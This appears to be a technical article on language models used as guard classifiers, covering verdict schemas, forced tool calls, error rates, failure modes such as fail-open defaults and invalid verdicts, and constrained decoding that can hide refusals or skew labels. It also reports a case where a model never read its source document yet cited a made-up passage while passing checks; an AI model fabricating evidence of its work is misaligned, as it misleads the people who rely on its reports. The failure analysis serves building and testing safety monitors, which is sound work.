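# Language models as guard classifiers: structured verdicts through tool calls and how they fail

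## What a guard model is and what its verdict must contain

A guard model is a machine-learning model that classifies content against a policy so that other software can allow the content, block it or send it to a human reviewer. Companies use guard models with chatbots, AI agents and social platforms. The guard doesn't answer users' questions or complete tasks for them. "Guardrails" is a broader term for all the rules and filters around an AI system.

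Some guards are purpose-trained, meaning that their makers trained them to output safety labels. According to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern in 2023, in which a language model reads a list of hazards and the content, then outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and any violated categories. Other guards are prompted, meaning that a developer turns a general language model, such as GPT or Claude, into a guard through instructions alone. Both kinds return a verdict, which is the guard's whole structured answer. One field of the verdict, the label, determines what happens to the content.

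### Where a guard sits

An input guard reads the user's message before the main model does, to stop jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and requests for other people's personal data. Blocking a message at this stage also saves the cost of running the main model. An output guard reads the answer before the user sees it. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by Artificial Analysis in partnership with NVIDIA, describes a case that only an output guard can catch, in which an image generator produces an inappropriate picture from a harmless prompt. Some products screen only the input or only the output, and some guards can score the prompt and response in a single call.

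A guard's position determines how much delay the user notices. An input guard can run at the same time as the main model, which hides the delay, but the main model may already have spent money or started an action by the time the guard flags the input. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore recommends a blocking check wherever starting the main model is costly or risky. Chatbots usually stream their answers a few words at a time, but an output guard that must judge the whole answer has to wait until it is finished. Traefik's *LLM Guard*, the documentation of a filter for network gateways, warns that output checks make the gateway hold back the entire stream, so the user gets the answer all at once after the full generation time.

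Agents need a guard in a third position, around their tool calls. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, which are functions such as "cancel this order" that the surrounding software runs on request. OpenAI's software kit for agents lets developers attach a guard to a tool. The guard runs before and after every use of that tool and can reject the call. Tool guards matter when several agents hand work to one another, because the kit runs the input guard only for the first agent in the chain and the output guard only for the agent that gives the final answer, so neither checks an order cancellation made by an agent in the middle.

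### One message from arrival to decision

Anthropic's *Content moderation*, a guide to using the company's Claude models as guards, includes an example comment that opens "Delete this post now or you better hide" and goes on to threaten the reader's family. The steps below are those of Traefik's filter.

The gateway first inserts the comment into a template, a prepared text that holds the policy and a slot for the content, and sends the result to the guard. The serving software splits this text into tokens, fragments of words that average three or four characters in English. The model then computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the serving software picks one, a step called sampling, and appends it to the text. This process repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks a token other than the most probable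 one; at temperature 0 it should always pick the most probable.

The gateway then checks the answer against a condition that the developer wrote. For Llama Guard, the condition is whether the answer contains the word "unsafe". If it does, the gateway blocks the comment and returns the standard web error "403 Forbidden". Otherwise, the comment passes. Developers can add a milder condition that only marks the message in the monitoring records. One of Traefik's samples blocks messages with a risk score above 0.7 and marks those above 0.5.

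Searching Llama Guard's output for the word "unsafe" works because the model writes almost nothing besides its verdict. A general model might well answer "This message is not unsafe", and the same check would block the message. So developers ask general models for an answer with named fields.

### The parts of a verdict

The usual format is JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields and their values that nearly every programming language can read. A verdict on the threatening comment could look like this:

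```json
{
  "label": "block",
  "categories": ["violent_crimes"],
  "reason": "Threatens the reader and the reader's family."
}
```

The application's control code compares `label` with the values it handles, here "safe", "review" and "block", and acts on the match. Anthropic's sample code uses either a true-or-false field or a risk level from 0 to 3. With the risk level, the application can block high-risk messages at once and refer users with many medium-risk messages to a human reviewer. Monitoring and routing software uses `categories` to count the kinds of content the guard flags, and can send threats to one review queue and spam to another. The user interface shows `reason`. Anthropic suggests showing it to the user whose message the application blocked, so that the user can rephrase, and a reviewer can read it if the user appeals.

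Other vendors ask for nearly the same thing. AWS's sample moderation prompt requests `policy_violation`, `category_list` and `explanation`. A short sample from UC San Diego has two fields. The program blocks or allows based on the first alone and prints the second. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes verdicts ranging from a single character, 0 or 1, to an object that also contains the numbers of the violated rules and a confidence.

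The developer specifies the verdict's format for both the model and the program in a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, their types and their permitted values. A schema for the object above would define `label` as one of three strings, `categories` as a list and `reason` as text. One way to give the model the schema is to declare a function, such as `submit_verdict`, whose arguments are the three fields. The model then returns its verdict as a tool call, an output that names the function and supplies its arguments. Vendors built tool calls for actions like cancelling an order, but a guard's function need not do anything, because the application reads only the arguments.

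### Purpose-trained against prompted guards

Llama Guard 3 has a list of fourteen hazards and answers "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes such as S1 for violent crimes. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library gives many guards a common interface. According to its documentation, the library converts Llama Guard's answer into a true-or-false value and a list of categories. The answer contains little else, so the library's "explanation" field holds only the raw text and the score stays empty. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, instead answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful.

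Sources disagree about whether such guards can adapt to custom policies. *LPG* (2026) classes Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma as static models that cannot, while the distillation paper describes Llama Guard's hazard list as swappable. Traefik's documentation probably has the practical answer, which is that a developer can change the categories in the prompt, but the pre-trained model keeps its answer format regardless of the prompt. Anyone who wants custom fields needs a general model or further training. Some guards, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, are trained to apply whatever policy the developer supplies, but even these are often limited in what they can return. Of the five that *SafePyramid* (2026) tested, only two could list an arbitrary set of violated rules.

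The main reason to choose a general model is that the developer can change its policy by editing the prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is not given the policy but infers it from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the policy means retraining. In Anthropic's guide, a prompted guard passes the comment "It is a great time to invest in gold!" until the developer adds a definition of "specialized advice" that covers investments, after which the same model flags it. A general model's wide knowledge of language also lets it recognise that "killed it", said of an actor, does not describe violence. It can also write down its reasons, which auditors want, though these are themselves generated text and may not be what produced the label.

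In *AdaGuard* (2026), Google's general model Gemma-4-26B, which had no guard training, outperformed every dedicated guard in the comparison on policies supplied at run time. It reached 88.8 on F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are right. It led the best dedicated guard, the paper's own 4-billion-parameter model, by only 0.6 points and needs far more memory. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat a model that reasons from the policy. General models also reflect their makers' views of what is dangerous. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Content moderation* warned that Claude may flag explicit material on an adult site even when the site's policy permits it.

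Guards also add delay. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed several on the same tests. Llama Guard 3, at 8 billion parameters, took 29 milliseconds and wrote about 3 tokens. GuardReasoner, a purpose-trained guard that writes out its reasoning before the label, took 792 milliseconds and wrote about 285 tokens. Since the two models are the same size, most of the difference comes from writing out the reasoning. The reasoning may have been worth the delay, because GuardReasoner's F1 on harmful requests was 81.0, compared with 68.8 for Llama Guard 3, although the two models' training also differed. A large general model that reasons before it answers adds the same kind of delay, with a bigger model generating each token.

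The cost of running a guard model depends mostly on the choice of model. Anthropic estimates that a platform with one billion posts of 100 characters a month would pay $3,610 a month with its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and $180,500 with the much larger Opus 5. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model* reported the same Haiku prices in October 2026, and noted that the new model splits text into slightly more tokens than its predecessor. A larger caveat is that the estimate counts the text of the posts but not the policy. OpenAI suggests policies of 400 to 600 tokens for its own guard. Sending a 500-token policy with every post would add 500 billion tokens a month, or about $50,000 on Haiku at list price. Platforms that can wait for verdicts put many posts into one request and pay for the policy once per batch, perhaps with a slight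 loss of quality. OpenAI reduces computing internally by using small, fast classifiers to pick out content that might matter, so that the reasoning model reviews only that content. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing in some of its launches as of October 2025.

### Counting a guard's errors

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 5,000 are harmful. Its guard flags 90% of the harmful messages (its recall) and 2% of the permitted ones (its false-positive rate).

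| | Guard flags | Guard allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Permitted | 19,900 | 975,100 | 995,000 |
| Total | 24,400 | 975,600 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 4,500 out of 24,400, or about 18%. More than four in five flags are on permitted messages, even though both of the guard's rates look good. This happens because harmful messages are so rare that 2% of the permitted messages is far more than 90% of the harmful ones. Reviewing every flag at one minute each would take people about 407 hours, including 332 hours on messages that broke no rule. To raise precision to 50% at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.45%.

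Benchmark scores don't show this, because benchmark makers deliberately collect harmful examples. ToxicChat, a set of real prompts to a chatbot, is about 7% toxic, and XSTest, a hand-written set, has 200 unsafe prompts among 450. The guard in the table has an F1 of 31 on the platform, but with the same recall and false-positive rate it would score 83 at ToxicChat's share of harmful prompts and 94 at XSTest's. To predict how a guard will perform on live traffic, a developer needs its recall, its false-positive rate and an estimate of how common harmful content is in that traffic.

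The false-positive rate also depends on the test material. Mozilla.ai measured Llama Guard 3 at 2.8% on XSTest and 12.6% on OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. For WildGuard, the library's *WildGuard* documentation reports 1.2% and 78.9%. The OR-Bench percentages are consistent with a sample of 95 prompts or a multiple of that, so they may rest on few items. Which error is more acceptable depends on the product. Artificial Analysis suggests that a consumer chat service tolerate some misses and a child-safety tool tolerate false alarms.

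### Four ways a verdict can fail

Sometimes a guard returns no verdict, because its server times out or because the model refuses to classify content it finds offensive. The application must then either let the content through (fail open) or block it (fail closed). As of October 2025, OpenAI's guardrails library reported "no violation" when a guard failed to run, unless the developer had switched on a stricter mode.

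A verdict is invalid if the program cannot use it, for instance a JSON object wrapped in a sentence, or a label of "probably fine" where the schema permits only three values. Mozilla.ai's library handles invalid verdicts differently for its two guards. If WildGuard's answer lacks the judgement on the request, the library marks the content as not valid, so it fails closed. For Llama Guard, it looks for "unsafe" and counts everything else as valid, so a garbled or empty answer would let the content through.

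A verdict can also be valid in form but wrong in substance. For example, the object may parse and its label may be one of the three allowed, but the label is "block" for a harmless remark that an actor "killed it". All 500 misses and all 19,900 false alarms in the table could be errors of this kind, and schema validation would catch none of them.

Finally, a verdict can be unstable. A guard may label a message "safe" on one call and "block" on the next, or the label may change when the vendor replaces the model. According to Traefik's documentation, one NVIDIA guard gives inconsistent results unless the developer sets the temperature to 0. The usual measure of instability is the flip rate, the share of items whose label changes when the guard classifies them again.

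## How a guard returns its verdict through a forced tool call

A forced tool call is a request setting that makes the model call a particular tool rather than letting it choose whether to call one. Developers of prompted guards use it to get the verdict as a tool call instead of prose.

### A worked example

Temporal makes software that runs multi-step jobs and retries the steps that fail. Its recipe *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides* gives sample code for a guard, a Claude model that labels user-submitted text `safe`, `review` or `block`. The verdict has three fields: a classification, a confidence and the reasoning. The recipe defines the verdict once, as a Python class, and generates the tool's schema from that class, so the schema the model receives always matches the fields the program expects.

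Written out in full, the important part of such a request could look like this:

```json
{
  "tools": [{
    "name": "submit_verdict",
    "description": "Record the moderation verdict on the comment.",
    "input_schema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "classification": {"type": "string",
                           "enum": ["safe", "review", "block"]},
        "confidence": {"type": "number"},
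        "reasoning": {"type": "string"}
      },
      "required": ["classification", "confidence", "reasoning"]
    }
  }],
  "tool_choice": {"type": "tool", "name": "submit_verdict"}
}
```

The `tools` part of the request declares the tool, and the `tool_choice` part forces the model to call it. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, Anthropic's servers add the tool's definition and directions for formatting a call to the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before the conversation. Because the request forces a tool, the servers also write the opening of the model's answer, a technique called prefilling. The answer then starts with the tool call, and the model can't write an introductory sentence first, even if the prompt asks for one.

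The response is a list of blocks, each with a type: `text` for prose, `thinking` for reasoning and `tool_use` for a tool call. The verdict is in the `input` field of the tool-call block. A few lines of Python can fetch it:

```python
calls = [b for b in response.content
         if b.type == "tool_use" and b.name == "submit_verdict"]
if len(calls) != 1:
    raise ValueError("expected exactly one verdict")
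verdict = calls[0].input
```

The program can now handle the verdict as ordinary data. Temporal's program applies a few fixed rules to it, which can raise the label to `block`, and then acts on the result. Programs should read the verdict's fields rather than search the raw text of the arguments. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* warns that model versions differ in how they write some characters, such as forward slashes, so a text search that works on one version can fail on the next.

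### A call with no function behind it

OpenAI's *Function calling* divides normal tool use into five steps. The application sends a request that lists the tools, the model returns a call, the application runs the matching function, the application sends the function's output back, and the model writes its final answer. A guard needs only the first two steps because `submit_verdict` needs no function behind it. Stopping when the call arrives avoids a second request, and it is safe because the vendor never runs the function. According to OpenAI's *How to call functions with chat models*, that is left entirely to the developer.

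A model that is free to ignore a tool like this can misinterpret it. *Tool choice* (Albert, 2024), a notebook in Anthropic's collection of sample code, declares a tool called `print_sentiment_scores` but contains no function of that name. The tool's arguments are three numbers for how positive, negative and neutral a tweet is. Albert sent Claude Haiku 5.5 a tweet about an incredible meal, deliberately without instructions, and let the model choose whether to call the tool. The model replied with congratulations and asked what the user had cooked. In its reasoning, it described the tool as odd because the tool takes scores as input instead of text. When Albert forced the tool call, the same tweet produced scores of 0.95, 0.02 and 0.03.

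A guard's verdict tool is odd in the same way, since its input is the judgement and not the content to be judged. Without forcing or a clear instruction, a guard might answer a comment instead of classifying it. In Albert's runs, forcing increased the request with the meal tweet from 641 input tokens to 772. If a guard's requests grew by the same 131 tokens, the platform in Anthropic's cost estimate, which has a billion posts a month, would pay about $13,000 more a month on Haiku 5.5.

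Anthropic recommends describing a tool in at least three or four sentences that explain what it does, when to use it and what each argument means. Temporal's description is one sentence. A forced model doesn't have to decide when to use the tool, but it does need to know how `review` differs from `block`, so the developer has to define the labels in the description or the prompt. Developers can also attach sample verdicts, and a simple one adds about 20 to 50 tokens. Anthropic also advises asking for a short explanation, because an argument that asks for the model's step-by-step reasoning may cause a refusal. A field named `reason` or `explanation` is therefore probably safer than Temporal's `reasoning`.

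### Where the pattern came from

OpenAI released its first models with function calling, gpt-4-0613 and gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, in June 2023. At the time, a request could include a schema only in a function's definition, where it described the function's arguments. Developers who wanted an answer with fixed fields therefore had a reason to declare a function even when they had no code for it to run.

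At that time the schema only guided the model. In OpenAI's tests on complex schemas, gpt-4-0613 scored below 40% (*Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, 2024). Developers made up for this with careful prompts, open-source tools and repeated requests. In late 2023 OpenAI added JSON mode, which made the model's reply valid JSON but didn't make it follow a schema. A guard in JSON mode could return `{"verdict": "fine"}` to a program that expected a field called `label`.

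OpenAI closed this gap on 6 August 2024 with Structured Outputs, which enforces a schema by blocking any token that would break it. Training alone had brought the newest model, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, to 93% on OpenAI's tests, and blocking raised that to 100%. Developers could enforce a schema on a tool's arguments with every OpenAI model that supported function calling, but on a model's ordinary reply only with the two newest GPT-4o models. Developers using older models therefore had another reason to put a verdict in a tool call.

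Anthropic took longer to offer schema enforcement. *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) announced it as a public beta on 14 November 2025, and it became generally available in February 2026. Albert had published his notebook on forcing in May 2024, and for the eighteen months between the notebook and the beta, forcing a tool was probably the most direct way to get named fields from Claude. Developers still teach the pattern, as Temporal's recipe shows, but it is unclear how common it is among guards today.

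### Tool calls compared with JSON output mode

In JSON output mode, the model's ordinary reply is a JSON object that matches a schema, and no tool is involved. OpenAI's JSON mode of 2023 has a similar name but no schema. On Anthropic's platform, the developer puts the schema in `output_config.format`, and the object arrives in a text block, which the program or a vendor's software library then parses. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* calls this feature "JSON outputs" and the equivalent for tool arguments "strict tool use".

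OpenAI advises developers to use function calling when connecting the model to tools, functions or data, and a response format when they only want to structure the model's reply. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* gives similar advice, recommending JSON outputs for extracting data and writing reports, and strict tools for agents' function calls. A guard like Temporal's reads one comment and returns one verdict, with no function to connect, so both vendors' advice points to JSON output mode.

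The choice is harder for a guard that needs real tools, such as one that looks up a user's earlier messages or finds the relevant policy before it decides. A schema on the reply can disable those tools. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, describe an agent at the chipmaker Infineon that extracts figures from the datasheets of electronic components, using tools to search a datasheet and read its tables. They attached a schema to the model's reply to get well-formed answers. On Claude models, the schema applied only to the final answer, so the tools kept working. They also ran Qwen, a model with openly published weights, on vLLM, a program for serving models. There the schema applied from the first token of every response. A tool call has to begin with a special token that the schema didn't permit, so Qwen could not call any tool.

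Qwen still gave the correct figure on every test item, but it never opened the datasheet and made up the passage it cited as its source. All of these runs passed a check of the figures alone, and the fault was found only when a person read the log of tool calls. Ye and Lin fixed it by removing the schema from the reply and adding a tool for submitting the answer. Qwen then used the search tools about as much as the other models did. The fix worked because submitting the answer was now a tool call like every other step, and nothing blocked the token that starts a call.

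A guard with the same fault could label a comment without reading the policy it was supposed to look up. Its labels might still be right often enough to pass a benchmark, as Qwen's figures were. But a guard that gets both the policy and the comment in its prompt doesn't need to call any other tools, so the Infineon case is not a reason to avoid JSON output mode for simple guards.

A submit tool can also fail. Over three repeats of 25 items, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 passed every item each time, while Qwen3.6-27B passed 23, 19 and 15. Most of Qwen's failures were runs that timed out or ended without the submit call. With reasoning switched off, Qwen passed 25, 24 and 24. Ye and Lin blame a known problem with running Qwen's reasoning mode on vLLM. In a separate test that forced tool use and gave the models empty or wrong documents, 35 of Qwen's 50 runs ended in errors.

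After a server update during the study, Qwen on the same set-up stopped making proper calls when the tool's schema was large (3.7 kilobytes). It repeated a single token until it reached the output limit, and the server still reported success each time. Small schemas caused no trouble, so a three-field verdict would probably have been safe. Two other open models never worked with the agent. The server rejected every request to DeepSeek-R1-70B, and the agent's program could not interpret the replies from Llama-3.3-70B. These failures show that a developer has to test the chosen method on the server that will run the guard, and log whether each call arrived. The results come from one company's servers over a few months, so they don't establish whether tool calls are generally more or less reliable than JSON output mode on open models.

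### What the settings guarantee

Anthropic's API has four tool-choice settings. Servers that follow OpenAI's format, such as Modular's, have the same four under slightly different names.

| What the model must do | Anthropic | OpenAI format |
|---|---|---|
| Either call a tool or reply in text | `auto` | `auto` |
| Call at least one of the tools | `any` | `required` |
| Call the named tool | `tool` and a name | `function` and a name |
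| Reply without any tool | `none` | `none` |

For a guard with a single tool, `any` and `tool` come to nearly the same thing.

Forcing a tool call ensures that the model calls the tool, but not that the arguments match the tool's schema. Strict mode enforces the schema, but Temporal's tool definition doesn't turn it on, even though Temporal describes the result of its forced call as always well-formed. Without strict mode, according to Anthropic, a call can contain arguments that the schema doesn't define or values outside the permitted list. Temporal's guard could in principle return "probably_safe" as its classification. Adding `strict: true` to the tool's definition prevents this.

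Forcing one tool also doesn't prevent the model from calling others. Albert gave the model a sentiment tool and a calculator, forced the sentiment tool, and sent a tweet by someone who had four cats, adopted two more and asked readers to guess the total. The response contained the sentiment scores and a calculator call to add 4 and 2. A program that read only the last block, as two other samples in the same notebook do, would have picked up the addition and missed the scores. Reading only the first block can also fail, because Haiku 5.5 can put a reasoning block before an unforced tool call. Albert therefore recommends finding blocks by their type.

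Extra calls are a particular concern for guards because the text under review, which strangers write, can trigger them. A guard that declares only its verdict tool can't call any other tool, but it might still call that one twice and give two different labels. Albert's remedy is the setting `disable_parallel_tool_use`, which limits the response to one call. Developers have to include it in the request that produces the verdict.

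OpenAI's API may differ here. According to *Feature request*, a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, forcing a named function produces only that call, while `required` allows several calls at once. When OpenAI launched Structured Outputs in 2024, it warned that parallel calls might not match their schemas and told developers to disable parallel calling.

### Models that reject forcing

Anthropic stopped supporting forced tool calls in most of its newest models during the second half of 2026. In July, its *Define tools* documentation listed only one model, Claude Mythos Preview, that rejected forced calls outright. Other models rejected them only when thinking, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, was on. At the time, Anthropic advised combining the `any` setting with strict mode, which guaranteed both a call and arguments that matched the schema.

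Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error when a request forces a tool call, a change from Fable 5 that Anthropic's *Migration guide* listed by early September. LiteLLM, which makes a gateway that translates requests between vendors' formats, explains that Fable 5.1 always thinks before it answers, and a forced call would skip the thinking. By 13 November, Anthropic also listed Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.2, and Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 as rejecting forced calls. Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 still accepted forced calls but answered without thinking.

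Forcing a tool call on a model that doesn't allow it returns error 400 (bad request) instead of a verdict. Temporal's program sensibly treats this error as permanent and doesn't retry, because the same request would fail again. A developer who upgraded the recipe to Opus 5.5 by changing only the model's name would get no verdicts until someone rewrote the request. The same can happen to guards written in OpenAI's format. LiteLLM's gateway converts OpenAI's `required` into Anthropic's `any`, so a guard that ran on Fable 5 through the gateway fails on Fable 5.1 even though its code doesn't contain Anthropic's setting.

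As a replacement, Anthropic recommends either leaving the tool on `auto`, with strict mode on and the tool named in the prompt, or dropping the tool and using JSON output mode. The options compare as follows, setting aside refusals and answers that hit a length limit.

| Request | Must the model return a verdict? | Must it match the schema? | Accepted by Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
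| Forced tool | Yes | No | No |
| Forced tool, strict | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tool on `auto`, strict | No, it may reply in prose | Yes, if it calls the tool | Yes |
| JSON output mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |

JSON output mode is the better replacement for a simple guard, because a guard with a tool on `auto` relies on the model following an instruction to call it. The comment under review is in the same prompt and may contain a conflicting instruction, such as a request to reply in plain text. A guard with lookup tools can use both features, since Anthropic allows strict tools and a JSON reply in one request. This shouldn't cause the fault that Ye and Lin found with Qwen, because the schema left the tools usable on Claude.

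Some customers cannot fully use either replacement. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, as of 4 December 2026, organisations that manage their own encryption keys cannot use either strict mode or JSON outputs on those two models. The models also reject forced tool calls, so these organisations have to ask for the format in the prompt and check every verdict in their own code, or use Opus 5.5, which supports schema enforcement for them. Amazon's Bedrock platform also limited schema enforcement in late October, offering it only for five older Claude models.

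The restrictions matter less for guards that handle large volumes, since these are likely to run on a small model to save money. As of 1 December 2026, Albert's notebook uses Haiku 5.5 because it still accepts forced tool calls. A guard built like Temporal's can keep its design on that model if the developer adds strict mode and can do without the model's thinking.

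## How a schema is enforced while the model writes

Developers can impose a schema on a model in three ways. They can describe it in the prompt or declare it as a tool's schema, a format that vendors train their models to follow. Both methods make an invalid verdict less likely. The third method is constrained decoding, in which the serving software blocks every token that would break the schema at each step. This makes an invalid verdict impossible, as long as the model finishes its answer and the software enforces every rule in the schema.

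### Prompts and training

Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, measured how often a model follows a schema when only the prompt tells it to. They gave Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, a schema and two examples, and asked for a matching JSON object. The model succeeded on 90% of the schemas for function calls, which are the closest in their collection to a guard's verdict, but on 13% of the schemas with 100 to 500 fields. A larger model would do better on both.

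Vendors improve on this by training their models on schemas, but some errors remain. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, a Claude model that calls a tool without strict mode may write a number as text (`"2"` instead of `2`) or leave out a required field. Errors this small can disable a guard. If a Python program blocks a message when `risk_level == 3` and the model returns `"3"`, the two values are unequal and the message passes.

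Constrained decoding prevents such errors, but it requires control over the step at which the software picks each token. Anyone who runs an open model has that control, but customers of a hosted model usually don't. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) cited OpenAI's GPT models as an example of models that couldn't be used with the technique for this reason. Those customers had to wait for the vendors to build constrained decoding into their servers.

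### From a schema to a mask

Consider a guard whose verdict has a single field, `label`, with the permitted values "safe" and "unsafe". The software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that can produce every valid answer and nothing else. Leaving out optional spaces, the grammar for this verdict has two rules:

```
verdict ::= '{"label": "' label '"}'
label   ::= 'safe' | 'unsafe'
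```

The grammar describes characters, but the model writes tokens. One model might write "unsafe" as a single token and another as "un" followed by "safe". The software must therefore work out which of the model's tokens, often more than 100,000, the grammar allows at each point. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, found that existing methods needed tens of minutes to prepare common grammars, and presented a method that prepares them almost 18 times faster.

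JSON schemas usually take less time to compile. In 2024 OpenAI put the delay at under 10 seconds for a typical schema and up to a minute for a complex one, and only on the first request, because its servers store the result. Anthropic stores a compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use. A busy guard sends the same schema with every message, so it has this delay only once. Adding a label to the schema means compiling it again, but rewording a description doesn't. A developer who changes the labels should probably send a test request before real traffic arrives, since a guard with a short time limit could otherwise fail on its first messages.

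The software then follows the answer as the model writes it and keeps track of what can come next. For a model that splits "unsafe" in two, the permitted tokens could look like this:

| Text so far | Tokens that can come next |
|---|---|
| nothing | `{` or `{"` |
| `{"` | `label`, or a fragment that begins it |
| `{"label": "` | `safe` or `un` |
| `{"label": "un` | `safe` |
| `{"label": "unsafe` | `"` or `"}` |
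| `{"label": "unsafe"}` | only the token that ends the answer |

At each position, the software and the model go through the same steps:

1. The software gives every permitted token a 1 and every other token a 0. This list is the mask.
2. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, exactly as it would without a schema.
3. The software multiplies each probability by the token's entry in the mask, which reduces the probability of every blocked token to zero.
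4. The remaining probabilities now add up to less than 1, so the software divides each by their sum. This is called renormalising.
5. The software samples a token from the result and adds it to the answer.

The steps repeat until the software samples the token that ends the answer. Because the mask blocks that token until the object is complete, the model can't stop early and leave out a required field. A length limit can still cut the object off, since it applies regardless of the mask.

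Masking can make a guard faster or slower. Some engines (the programs that compute the masks) save time by filling in text without running the model wherever the grammar allows only one option, as in the text before the label. On schemas for function calls, Geng and colleagues timed one such engine, Guidance, at 6.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 15.4 for the same model without constraints. The engine built into llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, took about 30 milliseconds per token.

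### The masked distribution

The steps above amount to one formula. Let $y$ be the text so far and $p(t \mid y)$ the probability that the model gives to token $t$ as the next one. Let $m(t \mid y)$ be 1 if some valid answer begins with $y$ followed by $t$, and 0 otherwise. The software then samples from

$$q(t \mid y) = \frac{p(t \mid y)\, m(t \mid y)}{\sum_{t'} p(t' \mid y)\, m(t' \mid y)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, but only permitted tokens contribute to it.

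A constructed example shows what the formula can hide. Suppose a guard answers with the bare label, and a message is so offensive that the model would rather refuse the task. Its first token opens a refusal, such as "I can't help with this", with probability 0.90. It is "safe" with probability 0.06 and "unsafe" with probability 0.04. The mask permits only the two labels, whose probabilities add up to 0.10, so renormalising gives

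$$q(\text{safe}) = \frac{0.06}{0.06 + 0.04} = 0.60$$

The program receives "safe" six times in ten, or every time at temperature 0. The mask leaves "safe" one and a half times as probable as "unsafe", as it was before. But it also keeps the refusal out of the verdict, and the refusal was probably the best evidence that something was wrong with the message.

OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this by letting the model refuse without following the schema. OpenAI returns the refusal in a separate `refusal` field. Anthropic sets the response's stop reason to `refusal`, and the accompanying text might not match the schema. In both cases the program can detect that there is no verdict. A developer who runs an open model behind an ordinary mask gets no such signal, but could add a label such as "cannot_classify" so that the model can decline within the schema.

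### When masking changes which label wins

Masking can also change the ratio between two labels' probabilities. *GrammarRL* (2026) explains that this happens because masking permits any token that can still lead to a valid ending, even if the model is unlikely to write that ending.

Suppose the model's first token is "safe" with probability 0.45 and "un" with probability 0.55. After "un", it would continue with "safe" half the time, which completes "unsafe". The other half of the time, it would write something the schema doesn't permit, such as "unclear" or "unsure".

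| Answer | Without a mask | Masking token by token | Conditioning on whole valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| unsafe | 0.275 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| unclear, unsure and similar | 0.275 | 0 | 0 |

Both "safe" and "un" can begin a valid answer, so the mask leaves the first step unchanged. If the software samples "un", the only valid continuation is "safe", and renormalising raises its probability from 0.5 to 1. The answer "unsafe" therefore gets the full 0.55 probability of "un", including the 0.275 that the model had assigned to "unclear" and "unsure".

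Conditioning on whole valid answers means discarding the invalid ones and rescaling the rest, which gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.275 / (0.45 + 0.275), or about 0.38. *AdapTrack* (2025) describes the aim as keeping the ratio between the probabilities of any two valid answers the same as it was without the constraint. Here "safe" starts out about 1.6 times as probable as "unsafe", but masking makes it less probable than "unsafe". At temperature 0, the masked guard therefore always returns "unsafe".

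Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, give the exact formula for the conditioned distribution. They replace the mask's 0 or 1 with $c(y, t)$, the probability that the model, writing freely after $y$ and $t$, would finish with a valid answer:

$$Q(t \mid y) = \frac{p(t \mid y)\, c(y, t)}{\sum_{t'} p(t' \mid y)\, c(y, t')}$$

In the example, $c$ is 1 for "safe" and 0.5 for "un", so

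$$Q(\text{un}) = \frac{0.55 \times 0.5}{0.45 \times 1 + 0.55 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.275}{0.725} \approx 0.38$$

This agrees with the table. The error arises because an ordinary mask treats every $c$ above zero as 1. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves an equivalent formula from Bayes' rule.

Park and colleagues also observed the effect in a real model. When they asked Mixtral, an open model, for a string of 0s and 1s that ends in 1, it complied about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and any five-digit string that starts with 1. Under masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model began with 0 about half the time, and the grammar then allowed only 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out the same grammar for an idealised model that gives every digit equal probability. With 17 valid strings, 00000 should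 appear once in 17 answers, but masking produces it in half of them.

Correcting the skew generally takes a lot of computation, because the exact value of $c$ depends on every possible continuation. Park and colleagues estimate it from repeated samples, and the estimates improve with more samples. Özgü and colleagues found that such sampling can take up to 20 times as long as plain masking. They instead train a small model on 1,000 unconstrained answers per grammar to predict $c$. Their method took at most 1.25 times as long as masking and reduced the gap from the correct distribution by a factor of four to five on average. They tested it on logical formulas and database queries, not on verdicts.

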